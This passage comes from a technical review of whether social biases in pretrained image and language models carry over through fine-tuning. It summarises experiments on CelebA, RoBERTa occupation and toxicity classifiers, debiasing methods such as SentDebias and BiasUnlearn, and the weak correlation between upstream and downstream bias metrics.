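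More data did not always help. In a similar test on MS-COCO, Wang and Russakovsky selected images in which the objects strongly predicted the person's gender. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 of these images widened the difference between the two source models. They suggest that the data were so skewed that relying on gender still helped the models. That would explain why both models stayed biased, but it explains less clearly why the choice of source model mattered more with more data. In the linear theorem, the source weights don't affect how much the fine-tuned model relies on a cue that varies in the target data, however skewed those data are.

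### Changing the mix of target images

Because fine-tuning data can overwrite a pretrained model's bias, Wang and Russakovsky tried fine-tuning on data less biased than the data the model would face in use. In their eyebags task, women made up only 20% of the people labelled with eyebags. They fine-tuned MoCo, a model pretrained without labels, on sets of 1,024 images in which this share varied, and always tested it on images with the original 20%. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with eyebags higher than a random image without them.

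| Share of women among training images with eyebags | AUC | Difference in false positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Moving from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of the bias without lowering AUC, and moving to 40% removed almost all of it but lowered AUC slightly. This requires collecting new images. Giving more weight to the existing images of women with eyebags also reduced the bias, but by less, with the difference falling from −0.45 to −0.34 at 30% and to −0.17 at 40%. With only 128 images, the mix had to change more to have the same effect.

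Changing the fine-tuning data also reduced the effects of under-representation. Wang and Russakovsky used Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from homes across countries and income levels. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on 128 images, 10% from Dollar Street and 90% from MS-COCO, whose images come mostly from richer regions. The model pretrained on ImageNet included the right object in its top five guesses for 8.4% of Dollar Street images. A model pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse dataset, did so for 13.1%. But raising the share of Dollar Street images in the fine-tuning set from 10% to 20%, about 13 more photographs, increased the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%.

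These results are good news for developers, who can choose their own data much more easily than they can change a pretrained model. But they do not show how much of the original bias came from pretraining. With a share of 20%, a model also learns from the eyebags data to associate eyebags with men, so changing the mix corrects inherited and newly learned bias together.

### How far frozen layers explain the disagreement

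Wang and Russakovsky believe that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. For example, suppose a frozen extractor describes a face with a single feature equal to its apparent age in decades, plus 1 if the person is a man. A 40-year-old man and a 50-year-old woman both get a 5. The head can only rescale this number, so it would give both faces the same output however balanced the training data was. Full fine-tuning could correct this by changing the feature. The head could also correct it by subtracting the extra 1 if the extractor had another feature for gender alone.

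Freezing the features therefore preserves a bias only to the extent that they mix the cue with what the new task needs. Deep Feature Reweighting, which relies on the two being separate, retrains only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. It has helped image classifiers overcome spurious correlations. Wang and Russakovsky point out that the comparable experiments used all of CelebA, not a thousand images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical images and found that it can raise accuracy for the worst-off group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

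The yellow square experiment fits this explanation, because balanced data removed the bias when all the layers could change but not when most were frozen. The CelebA experiment does not fit, because Salman and colleagues updated the whole network on 10,000 images with men and women perfectly balanced, and gender still had more influence on the model from the biased source. Wang and Russakovsky saw the source model's influence vanish with fewer than half as many images.

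Training settings may account for some of this. Salman and colleagues list 20 epochs with batches of 1,024 images, which would be only about 200 weight updates on a dataset of that size, but the theorem about overwriting assumes that training converges. Wang and Russakovsky tried 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out images, which may have let the new data overwrite more of the old model. They also moved to a new task, whereas the CelebA experiment kept the same one. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

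The other experiments in which bias survived full fine-tuning do not really conflict with Wang and Russakovsky's results, because people, fences and tennis balls were missing from their target data, or at least had no class there, while Wang and Russakovsky's target images showed both men and women. Whether the cue varies in the new data seems to matter at least as much as which layers the developer freezes. Developers can therefore correct a bias by choosing data only if they know to look for it, and few would think to include chain-link fences in an aeroplane dataset.

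### Biases that the new data teach

The linear theorem also predicts that a good pretrained model will not protect against a bias in the target data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by tinting ImageNet pictures. In one experiment, the colour of the tint depended on the label during training but not during testing. Two fully fine-tuned vision transformers, one of them CLIP, did hardly better on the test than a network trained from scratch to the same ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, the training pictures had no tint and the test pictures had random ones, and pretraining helped considerably. Pretraining can help a model handle new conditions, but not ignore a misleading clue that predicts the labels in its training data.

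They found the same with hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Models trained from scratch on CelebA do badly on blond men, and CLIP fine-tuned on the whole dataset was barely less biased. The researchers then made a dataset of 32 photographs of women and a copy of each with only the hair colour changed, so gender, age and hairstyle could not help to predict the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images gave a fairer model than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, and its overall accuracy was high. Networks trained from scratch on such images also became fairer but needed many more of them to be accurate.

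Fine-tuning on ordinary medical images can leave a bias in place. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an attention head, one unit in a transformer's attention layers, that picks up the annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. Before fine-tuning, it did so in 123 of 200 test images (61.5%). After the researchers trained only the last two layers and the classification head, the figure was 61.0%, and after full fine-tuning it was 62.5%. Of the original 123 images, 121 were still affected. If a hospital annotates its X-rays consistently, the annotations help to predict the label, so full fine-tuning doesn't penalize this behaviour. However, these figures cover only one component and don't measure how many diagnoses it changes.

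Pretraining can also leave a model slightly less biased than training from scratch would. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much classifiers rely on where something appears in the image. Fine-tuned models inherited some of this bias from ImageNet pretraining, but had slightly less of it than models trained only on the target data.

### Comparing many CLIP models

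All these experiments use a few source models, most of which were deliberately given a strong bias. Developers usually have to choose between popular models with less extreme biases, and it would help them to know whether the model that looks fairest before adaptation will also be fairest afterwards. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a link among CLIP models.

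They measured upstream bias in 29 models, using two kinds of test. One checks whether a model finds the right caption equally often for different groups of people. The other gives the model a neutral description, such as "a smart person", and looks at the 1,000 face images that match it best. Its score is the largest value, over all groups, of

ln( the group's share of those 1,000 images / its share of all the images )

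If a group makes up half of all the faces but 70% of the best matches, its value is ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34.

The downstream tests used ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different amounts of bias. Each was connected to the same language model to make a system that answers questions about images and writes captions. CLIP and the language model stayed frozen, and only a small two-layer network between them was trained. The tests measured differences in performance between groups, and how much the answers and captions exaggerated the link between gender or skin tone and other things in the picture.

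Combining the upstream measures, downstream measures and attributes gave 28 correlation tests, none of which was statistically significant. The strongest rank correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and most were weak. A model that did better on lighter-skinned people upstream did not reliably do so downstream.

This is only weak evidence that no link exists. With ten models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.65 to reach significance, so the tests could easily miss a moderate correlation. The upstream scores also depend on the choice of images. One model had the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole dataset but the highest on photographs with guitars. A ranking that changes that much between sets of images is unlikely to predict the ranking on a different task.

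Ramos and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that adaptation makes the models nearly identical. They used each model's features to compute the similarity between every pair of images, then compared these similarities across models. The average agreement was 0.940 for the original CLIP features and 0.994 after the trained connector. They reason that the connector has to translate every CLIP model's features into a form that the same frozen language model can use, which makes the translated features and their biases alike.

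The clear convergence shows that freezing an image encoder is not enough to make its bias ranking carry over. The trained connector and the language model can change far more than the single linear layer that Salman and colleagues trained, and the connector learned from more than half a million captioned images. The remaining differences could still be harmful. The adapted systems could also still be substantially biased, because they may all have converged on the same biases from the language model or the shared training data.

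### ImageNet weights and the gaps between groups

A developer may care more about whether to use pretrained weights at all than about where a bias came from. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared ImageNet weights with random starting weights on seven datasets, using the same range of training settings for both kinds of weights. Four datasets contain images of people, two contain images of skin conditions, and one, Waterbirds, pairs birds with misleading backgrounds.

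ImageNet weights generally raised overall accuracy, especially on the smaller datasets, and often raised accuracy for the worst-off group, but they did not consistently narrow the gap between groups. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 88% for one group and from 70% to 78% for another, both are better off but the gap is still ten points. Tan and colleagues regard these gains as a reason to use pretrained weights, which is a good reason where errors cause the harm but a less convincing one where the harm comes from unequal treatment itself.

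The benchmark cannot separate inherited bias from bias in the target data, because it has no pretrained models that differ only in bias. Its fairness results can also depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. On Facet, where the task is to tell whether a person's face is visible, the accuracy gap between men and women ranged from 4.2 to 6.8 points across optimisers. A small difference between two pretrained models could therefore reflect their training settings more than their biases.

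Tan and colleagues also found that many bias-reduction methods that work on Waterbirds do much less to reduce gaps between groups of people. A model can learn to ignore a simple cue such as a background or a yellow square, but differences between groups often have several causes, such as image quality and unequal numbers of examples. Experiments with artificial cues may therefore make inherited bias look easier to remove than it usually is.

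Results for medical versions of CLIP are also mixed. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), fine-tuning on chest X-rays made one model, GLoRIA, generally fairer across age and gender groups and made the others less fair. All the models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the outcome also depended on the pretrained model, though a bias score measured beforehand could not have predicted how.

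## Reducing bias in a language model before fine-tuning

Most of the image experiments started from a biased model and checked whether the bias survived fine-tuning. Researchers working on language models have also reduced a bias first, fine-tuned as usual, and checked whether the finished model was fairer. This approach is the closest counterpart to the first robustness-transfer experiments.

The hope that reducing bias before fine-tuning will work rests on the bias transfer hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over through fine-tuning and cause harm on the new task. Steed and colleagues also describe a weaker version, in which the pretrained model at least mostly determines the harm. Under both versions, changing a pretrained model's bias should change the bias of models fine-tuned from it.

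### Changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues tested this prediction on two tasks with RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights. The first task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had, based on their online biography. They deleted the pronouns from the more than 400,000 biographies, so the classifier had only indirect clues to gender, such as the word "mother". The second task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For this task, they measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay".

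To measure upstream bias for an occupation, they gave the pretrained model sentences such as "she is a nurse" and computed

ln( P(she, given "nurse") / P(she) ) − ln( P(he, given "nurse") / P(he) )

where P(she) and P(he) are the probabilities with the occupation hidden. If the word "nurse" doubles the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", the score is ln 2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 1.39. For the identity terms, they had the model complete sentences such as "Muslim people are ..." and measured how negative the 20 likeliest words were.

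They then changed the pretrained model in three ways before fine-tuning it:

- They added random noise to its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input.
- They replaced all its weights with random ones, as if it had never been pretrained.
- They used SentDebias, a method that finds the directions v₁, v₂, ... in which the embeddings of gendered words differ and subtracts them from every word's embedding h.

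The formula for SentDebias is

new h = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

The component of h in the gender directions is multiplied by 1 − γ. It disappears when γ = 1, but γ = 50 multiplies it by −49. High settings therefore reverse and magnify this component instead of removing it more thoroughly.

The table shows the accuracy of the fine-tuned models and how closely their bias, across occupations or identity terms, correlates with that of the ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

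| Change before fine-tuning | Accuracy, occupations | Correlation of bias, occupations | Accuracy, toxicity | Correlation of bias, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | – | 94.3% | – |
| Uniform noise | 82.1% | 0.67 | 93.1% | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.6% | 0.90 | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 80.4% | 0.93 | 67.4% | 0.64 |

The most informative result is the 0.93 for occupations without pretraining. A network trained only on the biographies ended up with almost the same pattern of bias as RoBERTa, so the biographies are enough to produce that pattern.

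SentDebias reduced the upstream bias but hardly affected the classifier. Even at γ = 50, the correlation was 0.96. The gaps also stayed about the same size, which the correlation alone doesn't establish, because it could be that high even if every gap had shrunk by half. The classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from "he" biographies as from "she" biographies.

Toxicity detection was a partial exception. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the term "gay", did not shrink and may have grown. The models with the least bias on this task were also much less accurate, so the reduction is hard to interpret.

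### How much the fine-tuning data explain

Before any intervention, upstream and downstream bias did correlate, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that this was because the web text used for pretraining and the text used for fine-tuning reflect the same culture. They tested this with a regression across all their models:

ln(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · (upstream bias) + β₂ · (share of "she" biographies) + adjustments for model and sentence template

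The TPR ratio is the true positive rate for "she" biographies divided by the rate for "he" biographies in the same occupation. Across the models that started from RoBERTa's pretrained weights, the coefficient on the share of "she" biographies in an occupation, β₂, was 0.633. A share ten percentage points higher therefore corresponds to a ratio about 6.5% higher (e^0.0633). The coefficient on upstream bias, β₁, was only −0.018. Lowering the upstream score by 0.3, as SentDebias did for nurses, corresponds to a 0.5% rise in the ratio, a tiny effect in the opposite direction to the one hypothesized.

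In the unmodified RoBERTa, upstream bias explained about 3% of the variation in the ratio. Adding the share of "she" biographies as a predictor raised this to 50%.

The toxicity results are less one-sided. The fine-tuning data still mattered more, but upstream bias also mattered. A 0.1 rise in the negative sentiment attached to an identity term went with a 3.7% rise in the false positive rate, while a ten-point rise in the share of the term's mentions that were toxic went with a 6.3% rise. In the unmodified model alone, the two coefficients were close, at 0.59 and 0.65.

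### Why balancing the data did not help

Steed and colleagues dropped biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had equal numbers of both, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest. The bias barely changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original), although balancing the data should have reduced it if the share of "she" biographies were the cause.

This is a problem for anyone using the regression to decide how to reduce bias. The share of "she" biographies is only a proxy for how people write about men and women in each occupation. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 "he" biographies and 200 "she" biographies, and the women's biographies describe different kinds of work. Keeping 200 of each makes the numbers equal, but the women's biographies still describe different kinds of work from the men's.

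For the toxicity task, the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's bias stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93 between its bias before and after the deletion. For a model without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09. RoBERTa had evidently learned from web text to associate some identity terms with insults, and the remaining comments did not counter those associations. The fine-tuned model classified the single word "gay" as toxic.

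The hypothesis holds in this case for the same reason that image models kept their response to chain-link fences when the new task had no fences. An upstream fix would be most likely to work here, but Steed and colleagues report SentDebias results only for occupations. Deleting the comments is also an unreliable fix for a model without pretraining, because a few mentions of a term in the fine-tuning data were enough to teach it the same bias.

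Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this with BERT, a similar model with about 110 million weights. Adding noise or skipping pretraining again made little difference to downstream bias, as did balancing the pronouns. They then searched BERT's vocabulary for words whose representations were close to those of "he" and "she", checked the list by hand, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This narrowed the gap for every occupation, in both the ordinary pretrained model and the one with added noise.

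That supports the view that the bias comes from the wording of the biographies. According to the paper's abstract, slight changes in co-occurrence rates have a significant effect, but the balancing experiment showed no such effect, so removing the words seems to be what worked. The title is also too strong, because Baksi and colleagues changed the pretrained model only with noise or random weights, and neither is a serious attempt to remove bias.

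### Training the encoder not to use a cue

Jin and colleagues had more success by adding a stage of fine-tuning before the final one. In this intermediate stage, they trained RoBERTa on a labelled task and reduced its bias with one of two methods.

Explanation regularisation penalises the model for relying on particular words. The loss is

classification loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where φ(w, x) is how much the prediction changes when word w is removed from text x, and the sum covers a list of group terms or dialect words. If removing "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowers a hate-speech score from 0.7 to 0.1, φ is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36α. To reduce the penalty, the model has to base its prediction on the rest of the sentence.

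Adversarial de-biasing, which is unrelated to adversarial examples, adds a second head trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as gender or dialect, from the encoder's features. The encoder learns to do the main task while making the second head fail.

The tests covered four kinds of task:

- Hate-speech detection used posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The bias score adds up, over the group terms, the difference between the false positive rate for sentences with that term and the overall rate, using 77,000 sentences built from templates.
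- Toxicity detection used tweets. The bias score is the false positive rate on tweets in African American English.
- Occupation prediction used the same collection of biographies as Steed and colleagues. The score is the average gap in true positive rate between men and women.
- Coreference resolution means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The score is the difference in F1 between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them.

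Lower scores are better in every row of the table. Where both stages use the same dataset, the researchers split it in half and used one half for each. The last column gives the result of reducing bias during training on the final task itself.

| First task → final task | Final task only | Two stages, no bias reduction | Two stages, bias reduced in the first | Bias reduced on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
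| Gab → Gab | 21.50 | 17.67 | 10.02 | 4.82 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 | 4.20 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 | 3.80 |
| Tweets → other tweets | 21.23 | 21.02 | 18.76 | 22.47 |
| Biographies → biographies | 13.83 | 12.59 | 11.99 | 9.61 |
| Biographies → coreference | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 | – |

(The two tweet figures with bias reduction are for adversarial de-biasing.)

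The first and third columns of numbers show that the intermediate stage made the final model less biased in five of six cases, usually without lowering its accuracy. But the second column shows that much of the improvement did not come from bias reduction. From Stormfront to Gab, the score fell by 7.8, and 6.0 of that came from training on a second hate-speech dataset. The remaining 1.8 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (3.3). When both stages used Gab, bias reduction clearly contributed, lowering the score from 17.67 to 10.02.

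This makes the two-stage model without bias reduction an essential control. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) similarly says that researchers should compare a model fine-tuned on debiased text with both the original model and one fine-tuned on the unaltered text. Otherwise, they may attribute an effect of fine-tuning itself to the debiasing.

In the coreference test, intermediate training on biographies made the model more biased, and reducing bias during that stage reversed only about half of the increase.

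Reducing several biases at once was less reliable. After a first stage on Gab and one of the tweet datasets, the Stormfront score was 8.40 or 8.90, depending on the method, compared with 11.04 without bias reduction. But after a first stage on Stormfront and the same tweets, one combination of methods gave a score of 21.25 on Gab, slightly worse than with no first stage. When the researchers added the biographies, one combination failed to produce a usable coreference model in five of six runs.

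### Why some of the correction lasts

Jin and colleagues tracked φ, the influence of group terms on the prediction, during the second stage of hate-speech training. After a first stage with explanation regularisation, φ started low and stayed low. The gradient of φ with respect to the encoder's weights was also small, so small changes to the weights hardly affected φ. Early updates could therefore improve accuracy on the new task without making the group terms influential again. This is more a description than an explanation, and a new dataset that strongly rewarded using those terms might still have restored their influence.

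Freezing the encoder preserved the correction best only in the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, though it should do so generally if fairness works like robustness. In that transfer, the bias score was 7.82 with a frozen encoder and 12.23 with full fine-tuning. From Gab to Stormfront, freezing gave a worse score than full fine-tuning (8.24 compared with 6.86). On the tweets, freezing raised the false positive rate from 18.76% to 35.20% and lowered accuracy from 91.20% to 83.25%. Penalizing the weights for moving away from their starting values did not help overall either.

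Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder has too little flexibility for the new task, so the classifier falls back on simple but misleading cues. Robustness differs because it limits how far the features can move, and freezing the encoder preserves that limit. Even if the encoder ignores a cue on one task, the model may rely on that cue in another, because the new head can combine the encoder's features differently.

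### How far the two studies disagree

Steed and colleagues concluded that upstream fixes are mostly futile in the cases they studied, while Jin and colleagues concluded that such fixes do transfer. Their results are similar on occupation prediction, the one task they share. The average gap fell from 13.83 to 11.99. Extra training accounted for 1.24 points of that drop and bias reduction for 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. Reducing bias on the final task lowered the gap to 9.61.

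The clearest success, on Gab, came from explanation regularisation, which trains the whole encoder to detect hate speech without relying on group terms. The final task requires the same skill. SentDebias, by contrast, deletes a few directions from the word embeddings and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The embeddings of "mother" and "father" still differ in other directions, and fine-tuning can use those differences when they help predict the label. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, call such projection methods "surface-level" because nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the bias afterwards.

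The amount of new data may matter too, because fine-tuning on a small dataset can overwrite less of what the encoder learned before. The Stormfront training set has only 7,896 sentences, while the occupation dataset has 255,710 training biographies, or about half that number in each stage of the transfer test.

The hate-speech scores also come from template sentences that differ from the posts in the final training set, so fine-tuning may not change the model's response to them much. On Stormfront's own test posts, the intermediate stage brought no improvement (18.09 without it and 18.03 with it), though these scores are less reliable because few posts mention a group.

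Steed and colleagues see the earlier results as compatible with theirs. The intermediate stage is a form of fine-tuning, and they too found that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

### Adding a correction after fine-tuning

A newer approach stores the correction as a separate set of weights. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such weights with LoRA for several language models, including Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. Their method, BiasUnlearn, makes stereotyped sentences less probable and sentences that contradict the stereotype more probable, and it penalises changes in how the model handles unrelated text. If the bias starts to reverse, training swaps the two sets of sentences.

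The researchers measured bias with StereoSet, a benchmark that counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. The ideal score is 50%. They then loaded the correction into the instruction-tuned version of each model, which its developer had fine-tuned to follow users' requests.

| Model | Original base model | Original instruction-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model with the base model's correction | Instruction-tuned model with its own correction |
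|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.19% | 65.23% | 53.61% | 49.18% |
| Llama 3-8B | 67.69% | 66.04% | 50.75% | 48.42% |

The correction worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned models as a correction trained directly for them, and it hardly changed their general language ability. Liu and colleagues conclude that once a base model is unbiased, models fine-tuned from it will be "essentially unbiased" too.

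Their experiment does not test this, because they added the correction last. Write W for the base model's weights, C for the correction and T for the change that instruction tuning makes. The model they tested was

W + T + C

where T came from training the uncorrected model. If a provider corrected the base model first, instruction tuning would start from W + C, and the result would be

W + C + T′

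The two are equal only if T′ = T. Training that starts from a corrected model has different gradients, and some of them may undo the correction.

Suppose the base model gives a gender cue a weight of 3, so a correction of −3 removes it. If a weight of 2 fits the fine-tuning data best, training will end near 2 wherever it starts. Fine-tuning the original model changes the weight by −1, and adding the correction afterwards gives 3 − 1 − 3 = −1. Applying the correction first sets the weight to 0, but fine-tuning then raises it to 2, so the correction has no lasting effect. The order makes no difference if the fine-tuning data never involve the cue, because the weight then ends at 0 either way.

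Instruction tuning seems closer to this harmless case, since it changed the StereoSet scores by less than two points. An early correction might well have survived it. But fine-tuning on a dataset of biographies or loan decisions that contains the bias is a much harder test, and StereoSet measures which sentences a model prefers, not how it makes decisions on a task. Liu and colleagues do show that the stereotypes survived instruction tuning, and that a provider can distribute one correction for several versions of a model.

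### Tests on newer language models

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) ran the missing test in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* by reducing each model's bias before fine-tuning it. They used Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion).

The correction uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. One term lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, a second raises that of the other answer, and a third penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities. A fourth keeps the model's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the original. The penalty on the difference is important because ordinary unlearning overcorrected and left Gemma choosing the anti-stereotyped answer with a probability of 100%, which is a bias in the other direction.

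The researchers then fine-tuned the original and corrected models with LoRA to make yes-or-no predictions about people from descriptions that state their sex. The models predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 for the Adult dataset, and made predictions about employment for ACS Employment and credit for German Credit. Each cell in the table gives the gap between men and women before and after the correction. The first column of numbers is the gap between the two answers' probabilities in the pretrained model, and the other three are gaps in the rate of positive predictions after fine-tuning.

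| Model | Pretrained model | Adult | ACS Employment | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

The correction removed 89% of Llama's upstream gap but less than 2% of its gap on the Adult dataset. Arzaghi and colleagues made 27 comparisons using three fairness measures and found an improvement in 23, with no significant loss of accuracy. They report that the effect is statistically significant, but it is mostly small on the two larger datasets. German Credit showed larger changes in both directions. Llama's gap more than doubled there, which may be partly chance because the dataset is small.

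Fine-tuning alone does not explain why the correction had so little effect. When the researchers froze Llama and trained only a logistic regression on its features, the gap on Adult still fell only from 0.302 to 0.299. A logistic regression on the original data, without a language model, had a gap of 0.326. Most of the gap evidently comes from the data, where income differs between men and women, and a classifier trained for accuracy will reproduce that difference even if the language model's bias was reduced beforehand.

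Corrections made at the point of use sometimes reduced the gap more than the upstream correction did. For Llama on ACS Employment, prompting the fine-tuned model to reconsider its answers cut the gap from 0.051 to 0.021, and combining this with the upstream correction cut it to 0.007. But for Phi-3 on the same task, the combination raised the gap from 0.075 to 0.157.

Fine-tuning on data that look harmless can also make a fair model unfair. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), Qwen and Llama models gave answers that conflicted with gender equality in 0.6–3.4% of cases before fine-tuning and in 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Every training example was appropriate in its own context, but the models applied the same behaviour in contexts where it was inappropriate. The experiment did not start from deliberately debiased models, but it gives reason not to rely on a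 good fairness score from before fine-tuning.

For such reasons, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) argue in *RobustDebias* for reducing bias during fine-tuning instead of before it. The case for reducing bias in the original model is stronger when developers adapt it with prompts alone, because Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias after Prompting* that biases carry over in that case.

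Another possibility is to keep the bias from forming. Trhlik and colleagues changed the pretraining text of small BERT-like models, which take about 30 GPU-hours to train instead of more than 500. Adding a copy of every gendered sentence with the genders swapped clearly reduced bias, while duplicating the same number of random sentences had only a small effect. Deleting toxic sentences also reduced bias, and by more than deleting the same number of harmless ones.

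A model pretrained this way has no old stereotype that fine-tuning could bring back, so its fairness might last longer than that of a model corrected after pretraining. But it could still learn the bias from the fine-tuning data, as Steed and colleagues' randomly initialised networks did. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias only in the pretrained models, which are too limited for more advanced tests of bias on real tasks.

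## Measuring bias transfer in language models, and why studies disagree

Robustness can be measured as robust accuracy both before and after fine-tuning, but bias studies often compare an association score before fine-tuning with a gap in error rates afterward. If the two don't correlate, the bias may not have transferred, or the metrics may measure different things.

### Association scores and error gaps

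Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the most common association score predicts errors on a task. They used word2vec and fastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the context. The score, called WEAT (Word Embedding Association Test), compares two sets of target words, such as male and female words, with two sets of attributes, such as career and family words. For each target word w,

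a(w) = average cos(w, career words) − average cos(w, family words)

and the WEAT score is

( average a of male words − average a of female words ) / standard deviation of a over all target words

If a averages 0.10 for male words and −0.06 for female words, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the score is 1.6. A score of zero means the two sets are equally close to careers.

One downstream task was coreference resolution on WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences about people in 40 occupations. A biased system might correctly link "he" to the farmer in "The nurse treated the farmer because he was screaming" but fail when the pronoun is "she". The other tasks were detecting hate speech in English and in Spanish tweets. The researchers measured gaps between groups in recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

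To get a wide range of biases, they made some embeddings more biased and others less. One method removed up to 5% of the training text. The other adjusted the finished embeddings, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. They then froze the embeddings and trained a task model on top, so that training on the task data could not undo the changes.

Even under these favourable conditions, WEAT did not reliably predict the downstream gaps. In coreference resolution, it had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps for word2vec but no significant correlation for fastText. In English hate speech detection, its correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers adjusted the finished embeddings and negative when they changed the training text. In Spanish, the only positive correlation came from one small subset of the results and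 was probably noise.

The choice of embedding method could reverse a gap. Before any adjustment, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Studies disagree partly because their WEAT word lists don't match the downstream tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with lists drawn from the tests themselves, and found a moderate to high correlation for coreference but still a weak or absent one for hate speech. Systems could be unfair even when their embeddings had a WEAT score of zero, meaning no measured bias, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias.

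### Upstream scores that disagree with one another

Newer models such as BERT represent a word differently in each sentence, so researchers have to choose a sentence to put it in. They usually pick a template that seems neutral, such as "This is the ...". In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) tested whether such templates are interchangeable. They drew 20 random subsets of occupations, measured BERT's gender bias on each, and compared the results across templates. Some correlations between templates were weak or negative. The results were more consistent when the score used BERT's representation of the occupation word instead of the whole sentence.

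They then compared several upstream scores with three downstream measures in five models and found "no tangible evidence of intrinsic bias relating to extrinsic bias". A few pairs of measures correlated strongly, but five models are too few to tell which of these correlations are real.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that the correlation between upstream and downstream bias can depend heavily on the test data. One upstream score correlated strongly with downstream bias when the researchers computed both on the same dataset, but the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when they computed the upstream score on WinoBias instead. A strong correlation may therefore come partly from using the same sentences for both measurements.

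*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison of 19 models, including BERT and GPT-2. For toxicity and sentiment, it compares two upstream scores with four downstream measures, separately for gender, race and religion. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73. Fewer than half were positive, and only a few of those were statistically significant.

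Matching the upstream and downstream measures raised their correlation in some cases. One upstream score measures whether a group's name is closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, while one downstream score measures the toxicity of text the model writes. When Cao and colleagues switched the upstream word lists to toxic and non-toxic words, the correlation for gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. But using the same racial groups for both measures in a stereotype comparison raised the correlation only from −0.08 to 0.19, which is not significant.

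Downstream measures can be unstable too. Raising GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random but doesn't change the model itself.

### People in the text and people who use the model

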